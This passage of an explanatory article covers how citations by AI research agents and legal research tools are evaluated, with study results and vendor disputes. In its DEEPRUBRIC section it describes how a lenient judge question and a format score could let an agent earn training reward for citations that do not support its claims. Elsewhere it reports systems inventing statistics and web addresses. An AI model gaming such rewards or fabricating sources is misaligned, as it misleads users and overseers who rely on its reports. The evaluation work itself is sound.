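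FullCite's design also favors high support scores. It makes a model follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation of at most 512 characters and the name of its source document. A model that writes both together can easily make one a paraphrase of the other. Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that this probably makes the two texts more similar whether or not the source supports the claim. The judge also sees a short quotation instead of a long page, where it could miss a fact halfway down.

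An older comparison, *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), suggests that writing from quotations reduces the citation errors that topical closeness causes. Systems attached some citations because the source shared keywords with the sentence. In one example, a system cited a source about the style of international standards documents for a sentence about plain English, because the two styles have similar purposes. These errors were common in systems that added citations after writing the answer, and far less frequent in systems that wrote directly from quotations.

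The test was also easier than an open web search. Each question came with an average of 1.6 to 5 documents chosen for answering it, and the team had removed examples without explicit evidence. FullCite declined to answer when the model failed to produce a valid quotation after three retries. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, this happened 42% of the time in the version that corrects near-miss quotations and 57% in the version that enforces exact wording. The web agents in the PwC study had no such filter, and the frontier models nearly always produced a report.

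A model can quote accurately and still miss the best evidence. With near-miss correction on ASQA, the small model Qwen3 8B scored 81 out of 100 for choosing the right documents but 62 for choosing the right passages within them. On biomedical questions, the scores were 49 and 24. Some of the "wrong" passages may still support the sentences that cite them, because the right passages were chosen to answer the question rather than to support particular sentences.

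### A training reward that asks a weaker question

Developers also use these judgements to train agents, so a lenient question can affect what an agent learns to write. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent by reinforcement learning. A model judge scores the agent's reports, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Citations make up 20% of the total reward.

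For each claim with a citation, the judge gives two scores:

| Score | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, *r* | "Most information" in the claim has support | More than half has support | The passage is largely unrelated, or most key points don't match |
| Precision, *p* | "Some key points" have support | (not used) | The passage is almost unrelated |

A claim's score is *F* = 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), and the citation reward combines the average of these scores with a score for format:

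$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F} + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Suppose the agent writes that the heart drug cut admissions by 30% in a 2021 trial, and cites a passage that has the figure but not the year. If the judge gives it an *r* of 0.5, the passage still gets a *p* of 1 because it supports some key points, so *F* is 0.67. If precision also allowed half credit, *p* and *F* would both be 0.5. With perfect formatting, a report full of such citations would earn a citation reward of 0.8, compared with 1 for full support.

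The lenient question can't produce a reward for topical closeness alone, because *F* is 0 whenever *r* is 0. But the format score can, because it rewards links to passages the agent actually retrieved, enough different sources, and citations spread evenly through the report. A well-formatted report could therefore earn 0.4 even if none of its citations supported anything.

Precision also does little to penalize unnecessary citations, since the judge gives one verdict for all the passages cited for a claim. If the agent cites the results passage and the design passage together, *p* is 1, whereas ALCE would give the pair a precision of 0.5.

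The wording goes back to *LongCite*, where Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) adopted it for a sensible reason. They were concerned that ALCE's entailment model overlooks partial support, so they had GPT-4o count a passage as "relevant" if it supported at least some key points of the statement. This was more lenient than Liu and colleagues' rule, which also required the sentence's citations to fully support it when taken together. But *LongCite* judged each passage separately, so a useless one still lowered the score. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a similar research agent, joined a claim's passages into one text and checked whether that text was relevant. Zhu and colleagues adapted their citation reward from *DR Tulu*'s.

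How much the wording affects an agent is unknown, because neither training study compares it with a stricter version. Zhu and colleagues do report citation scores on ScholarQA, a benchmark of scientific questions, at three stages of training:

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After 75 steps | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| After 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

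Recall rose more than precision over the whole run, so the reward as a whole didn't prevent better support. After step 75, however, only precision kept rising. This would happen if the agent was learning to satisfy the easier question, but it might also happen if the agent had reached its limit on recall. The result comes from a single run.

DR Tulu's training gives some evidence that a citation reward of this kind has an effect. Its developers switched the reward off after 650 steps because the score had levelled off and the judging was slow. They switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because the agent's citations had got worse. Measuring the effect of the wording would require training two copies of an agent, one with the lenient question and one with the strict question, and having a third party's judge or human assessors check the citations.

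### Finding the step where a citation goes wrong

Many deep-research systems use several agents, so a bad citation in the final report can start at different points. A searcher finds and condenses pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to identify which agent made the mistake. They compare each agent's output with its input, instead of comparing only the final report with the original pages.

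Their method distinguishes four errors. Suppose the orchestrator writes that the heart drug cut admissions by 30%:

| Error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The researcher's notes don't support the claim |
| Reliance on uncited input | The notes support it but give no source |
| Uncited output | The notes give a source, and the orchestrator leaves it out |
| Insufficient citations | The claim needs two of the sources in the notes, and the orchestrator cites one |

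A developer can't reliably tell these cases apart by checking only the finished report. In the second and third cases, the claim may be true and well documented somewhere in the system, so the developer needs to fix the citation, not the claim.

The team applied the method to 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks and the three top-ranked open-source systems on its leaderboard. They judged citations against the pages each system had retrieved, which avoids problems with pages that have since changed or no longer open.

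| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations among final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of AI-Q's errors were missing or incomplete citations rather than invented content. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the identification numbers of internal notes, which readers can't look up. TrajectoryKit, which ran entirely on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. These systems failed in different ways despite having the same kind of architecture. Hirsch and colleagues think the most likely reason is the strength of the underlying models, although they didn't test this by swapping models.

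The orchestrator's shares are easy to misread because the method works backward from the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's 84.7% therefore covers sentences in which the orchestrator made the last error, some of which may already have been wrong. When the team sampled each agent's output separately, AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of its sentences and its researcher in 71%. The agents' extracts from single pages had an error rate of only 4%.

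The method is a model judge and makes errors. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.71 before a third settled their disagreements, so the method's agreement with people is close to the agreement between people on this task.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q, using 50 English tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

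| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Original extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

Precision is so much higher than recall partly because it uses LongCite's lenient question and partly because recall also counts claims with no citation. The ± figures are standard errors. The gains in recall are about one standard error or a little more, so 50 tasks are too few to be sure of them. The gain in precision from using the original extracts is better supported, and it fits with the low error rate the team had measured for those extracts.

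## Legal research tools: whether the source itself can be relied on

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes the source's content as given, so it can't show whether the source is still valid. This matters a great deal in law, because an overruled opinion stays in the database word for word and matches a lawyer's question as well as it did before.

Suppose an assistant writes that US courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, and cites the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The opinion sets out that standard, so the sentence passes the "according to the source" test. But the Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the opinion is not a reliable source for current law, even though it fully supports the sentence. An assessor can't reject the citation on the opinion's age alone, because that would also rule out every older case that is still in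 force. The assessor has to know about later cases to tell which older ones have been overruled.

### The Stanford study

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; first released in May 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance articles written by lawyers at Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without searching any documents.

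The team registered its 202 questions publicly before the test:

- 80 were general research questions, including 20 from practice papers for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on place or time, for example because appeals courts disagree or the law had recently changed.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

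People with legal training graded every response by hand. A response with any false statement, however minor, was incorrect. Correct responses then got a second label:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Grounded | The key statements cite legal sources that support them and apply to the question |
| Ungrounded | Key statements have no citation |
| Misgrounded | A key statement cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply |

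A response counts as *hallucinated* if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as *incomplete* if it is ungrounded or the tool gave no useful answer. The study's counts give these rates:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
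| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it so often gave no complete answer.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement. If errors were spread evenly through the text, the rates in the last column would equal roughly 10% per hundred words for Lexis+ AI, 15% for Westlaw and 30% for Ask Practical Law AI. Length therefore explains only part of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI.

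### One label for two faults

Magesh and colleagues deliberately combine support and reliability in the label "misgrounded." In the legal sense they use, a grounded answer has to rest on the law that governs the question. An answer is therefore misgrounded if it faithfully reports a case that has been overruled or comes from the wrong jurisdiction. They point out that computer scientists, by contrast, call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents provided, whatever their quality.

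Their examples look quite different once the two parts are separate:

| Answer | Does the source support it? | Is the source in force? |
|---|---|---|
| The undue burden standard applies to abortion laws, citing a later case that describes *Casey* (Lexis+ AI) | Yes | The later case is, but the rule it describes is not |
| The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that using the interest on clients' pooled funds for charity is automatically a "taking" of property (Westlaw) | Yes, if the source is the opinion of the court's first panel | No, a larger panel of the same court overruled it |
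| The Eleventh Circuit has not settled the test for retaliation over medical leave, citing its own recent ruling and two from trial courts (Lexis+ AI) | Each ruling seems to support the sentence about it, but not the claim that the test is unsettled | The appeals ruling controls, and the older trial-court rulings can't override it |
| Police may search a car for a wallet if the driver has no documents, citing *People v. Lopez* (Lexis+ AI) | No, *Lopez* overruled that rule | Yes |
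| Missouri makes sleeping on state land a misdemeanour, citing *Byrd v. State* (Lexis+ AI) | The case describes such a law, then strikes it down | Yes |

All five count as hallucinated, but a developer would have to fix them differently. To fix the second, the tool needs data on which opinion replaced which. In *Lopez*, the tool had the right case but misstated it. The verdict on *Byrd* depends on how much of the opinion the assessor reads, since someone who saw only its description of the law could reasonably mark the sentence as supported.

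The published labels can't separate these faults, partly because the team judged groundedness only for correct responses. An answer that states overruled law as current is incorrect, so its citation gets no groundedness label.

A separate list of causes comes closer to measuring whether the sources can be relied on. *Inapplicable authority*, which covers sources that are overruled or from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 23% of Westlaw's and 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's. That is about 12 to 15 responses per tool, or 6 to 7% of the questions. So although Westlaw hallucinated twice as often as the others, it was no more prone to this fault. Most of its hallucinations involved errors of reasoning, such as reporting the opposite of what a court had decided. But the inapplicable authority category also includes sources on the wrong subject.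 When asked about a bankruptcy deadline, Lexis+ AI cited a case about tax court deadlines, which may still be good law.

The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth person, grading only from the written instructions, reached the original outcome on 85% of 48 responses, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures measure agreement on the three final outcomes, so they don't show how well people would agree on support or reliability alone.

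### Why a warning flag is not enough

Legal databases already record some of this information. Westlaw's KeyCite system puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. Because the flag applies to the whole case, a program that rejected every citation to a flagged case would make errors in both directions. It would reject cases that a court has overruled on one point but that may still be sound on the point the answer needs. It could also accept a case with a faulty passage. The case that Lexis+ AI cited for the undue burden standard had a favourable symbol in LexisNexis's own system because no court had overturned that case, but the relevant passage relied on *Casey*.

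Filtering citations can make an answer harder to check. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat statements from overruled cases without citing the cases. One answer matched the wording of a Missouri opinion that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, but the opinion appeared only in the search results below the answer. The researchers suspect that the tool writes its sentences first and then suppresses citations to flagged cases. If so, the filter removes the citation but leaves the statement that relies on the overruled case, and an audit that scored only the citations would show an improvement.

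### What the vendors said

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In *AI on trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for research into cases and statutes. This objection fairly explains the tool's many incomplete responses, but it explains the errors in the answers it did give less well. The company says it offered access to the Westlaw tool shortly before publication. Magesh and colleagues say the company had refused three requests and gave access only after the first results came out.

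After the Westlaw results were published, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. Excluding the false-premise and simple-fact questions from the study's counts raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%, and its accuracy only from 42% to 45%. On the bar exam questions, its accuracy was 55%. Unusual questions therefore can't explain most of the gap. Different grading might, since the study failed an answer for one trivial false statement, and the company's post doesn't give its criteria or questions.

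In *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, LexisNexis welcomed the comparison with its rival and restated its promise, which was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In practice, this means the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would keep that promise. When they asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI gave them a real case by another judge.

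### Later tests

The tools have changed a lot since 2024, and public tests have not kept up. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025, tested ChatGPT, three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of practising lawyers on 200 legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 74 to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and all the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The test therefore can't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved.

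These results show why an answer's accuracy and its sources need separate scores. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at 80%, but scored 6 points lower on "authoritativeness", which covers whether the answer cites "relevant and valid" law. On a question about all 50 states, both ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers with poor sources. But authoritativeness combines whether a source is on topic, whether it supports the answer and whether it has legal force, so a low score doesn't show which of these failed.

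LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer in April 2026 over a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that citing real cases didn't excuse the lawyer. One brief can't show how often this happens, but a check for invented cases would have missed these problems.

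### Rating sources for reliability

Other fields have no equivalent of a court's power to overrule, so someone has to judge how good a source is. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya et al., 2024), specialists in 32 fields wrote questions and judged AI answers to them. They rated whether the evidence supported each claim and, separately, whether its source was reliable. A cardiologist could record that a health blog fully supports a sentence about a heart drug but is a poor source for it. This method takes a specialist's time for every answer, and the specialist's rating of a journal or website is still subjective.

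Language models may not judge a source's reliability well. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions and examined which pages influenced their answers. A page's relevance to the question had a large effect, while features that people treat as signs of credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little. Those features are only rough signs, since a bad page can have a long list of references, and the models tested are now old. But if newer models behave similarly, a close match to the question will make a page more likely both to appear in the search results and to influence the answer, and the page's reliability will have little effect on either.

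### Links to pages that may never have existed

The simplest part of reliability is whether the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 23,269 links that ten models, mostly from 2025, gave in answers to DeepResearch Bench tasks. It classed a dead link as *stale* if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had a copy, and as *hallucinated* if it didn't.

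| System | Dead links | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The distinction is useful because the two faults have different remedies. About two thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once been real pages, so a fresher search index would help. None of GPT-4o's dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the model made up the addresses.

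Rao and colleagues call their range of 3% to 13% a lower bound, partly because the archive is incomplete. But gaps in the archive inflate the figure, because a real page that nobody archived counts as hallucinated once it disappears. They also left out pages that block automated visitors, though nearly all of those turned out to be live. The range is best read as the share of links that are dead and have no archived copy.

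Dead links are at least easy to fix. When three newer models could use a link checker and revise their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the checker only tests whether the address works, so a live page that doesn't support the sentence will still pass.

### Recording who has an interest

A source can be real, current and accurate, and still be written by someone with a stake in the matter. Suppose an answer recommends a heart drug and cites a review by a paid consultant to the manufacturer. The review may fully support the recommendation, but readers would want to know about the payment.

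*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* treats a source's relationship to its subject separately from whether the source supports a claim. It sets out four conditions for a harmful omission: the source has a relationship to the subject, the answer adopts the source's claim, the relationship would affect how a reader takes that claim, and the answer doesn't disclose the relationship. If any condition is unknown, the case stays unresolved, so missing evidence never counts as independence. The proposal has been tested only on artificial records. Those tests show that the program follows its own rules, but whether people could apply the conditions consistently to real answers is unknown.

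Some of the same researchers tried rating real pages. Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe four ratings from 0 to 1: the strength of the page's interest in the subject (*I*), how far it advocates one side (*A*), how poorly it discloses the interest (*O*), and how independent it appears (*P*). The page's score is

$$S = (I \times A \times O \times P)^{1/4}$$

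If the consultant's review gets 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, its score is 0.73. Of the 186 pages the reviewers could rate, 72 (39%) scored at least 0.5. The share was 55% for product recommendations and software comparisons, but 20% for health, finance and local services. These figures are tentative because each group had only five questions and each page had only one reviewer, so nobody knows whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

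Because the ratings are multiplied, a page that fully discloses its interest scores 0 however strong the interest is. That score seems right for someone reading the whole page. But an AI system may retrieve only an excerpt, which could omit a footnote containing the disclosure.

Removing risky pages also removes evidence. Withholding every page with a score of 0.5 or more would have kept only 62% of the evidence, measured by giving more weight to higher-ranked pages. Keeping the page and telling the reader about the relationship avoids that loss, though Zhou and Qian have not yet tested this approach on generated answers.

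### Should an assessor judge whether the source is right?

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the source's truth out of AIS. To judge whether a source is true, an assessor has to look beyond the cited passage, and there is no clear point at which to stop checking. The label would also depend on the assessor's knowledge and opinions, whereas two people who disagree about a diet or a political party can still agree on what an article says about it.

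This is a strong argument for keeping truth out of the support label, but a weaker one against measuring reliability at all, because some questions about reliability require little opinion. Whether the Supreme Court has overruled *Casey* or a journal has retracted a paper is a matter of record, while a think tank's trustworthiness is much more open to dispute.

The choice of labels causes practical problems. Suppose that 80 of 100 legal citations support their sentences and are in force, 8 support them but have been overruled, and 12 don't support them.

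- **Support only:** The score is 88%. Assessors need only the sentence and the passage, and a model can do much of the work. But the score includes eight citations that could lose a client's case.
- **One combined label:** The score is 80%, which is closer to what a lawyer needs. Every label now requires legal research, and the 20 failures don't show whether the tool misread its sources or chose outdated ones.
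- **Two labels:** The evaluator can report both 88% and 80%, and the developer can see which fault is more common. If specialists check reliability only for citations that passed on support, they have 88 to check instead of 100.

It helps to have different people assign the two labels. An assessor who knows that a case has been overruled may be tempted to mark the sentence as unsupported, which would merge the labels again.

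Reliability labels also go out of date. In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The study counted this as a hallucination because the cited article reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on their possessing guns. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024. A support label from the spring would still be correct, because the article doesn't support the answer, but the article's account of the law is now out of date. A reliability label should therefore include a date and the evidence behind it, such as the name of the overruling case, so that a later evaluator can check whether it still holds.
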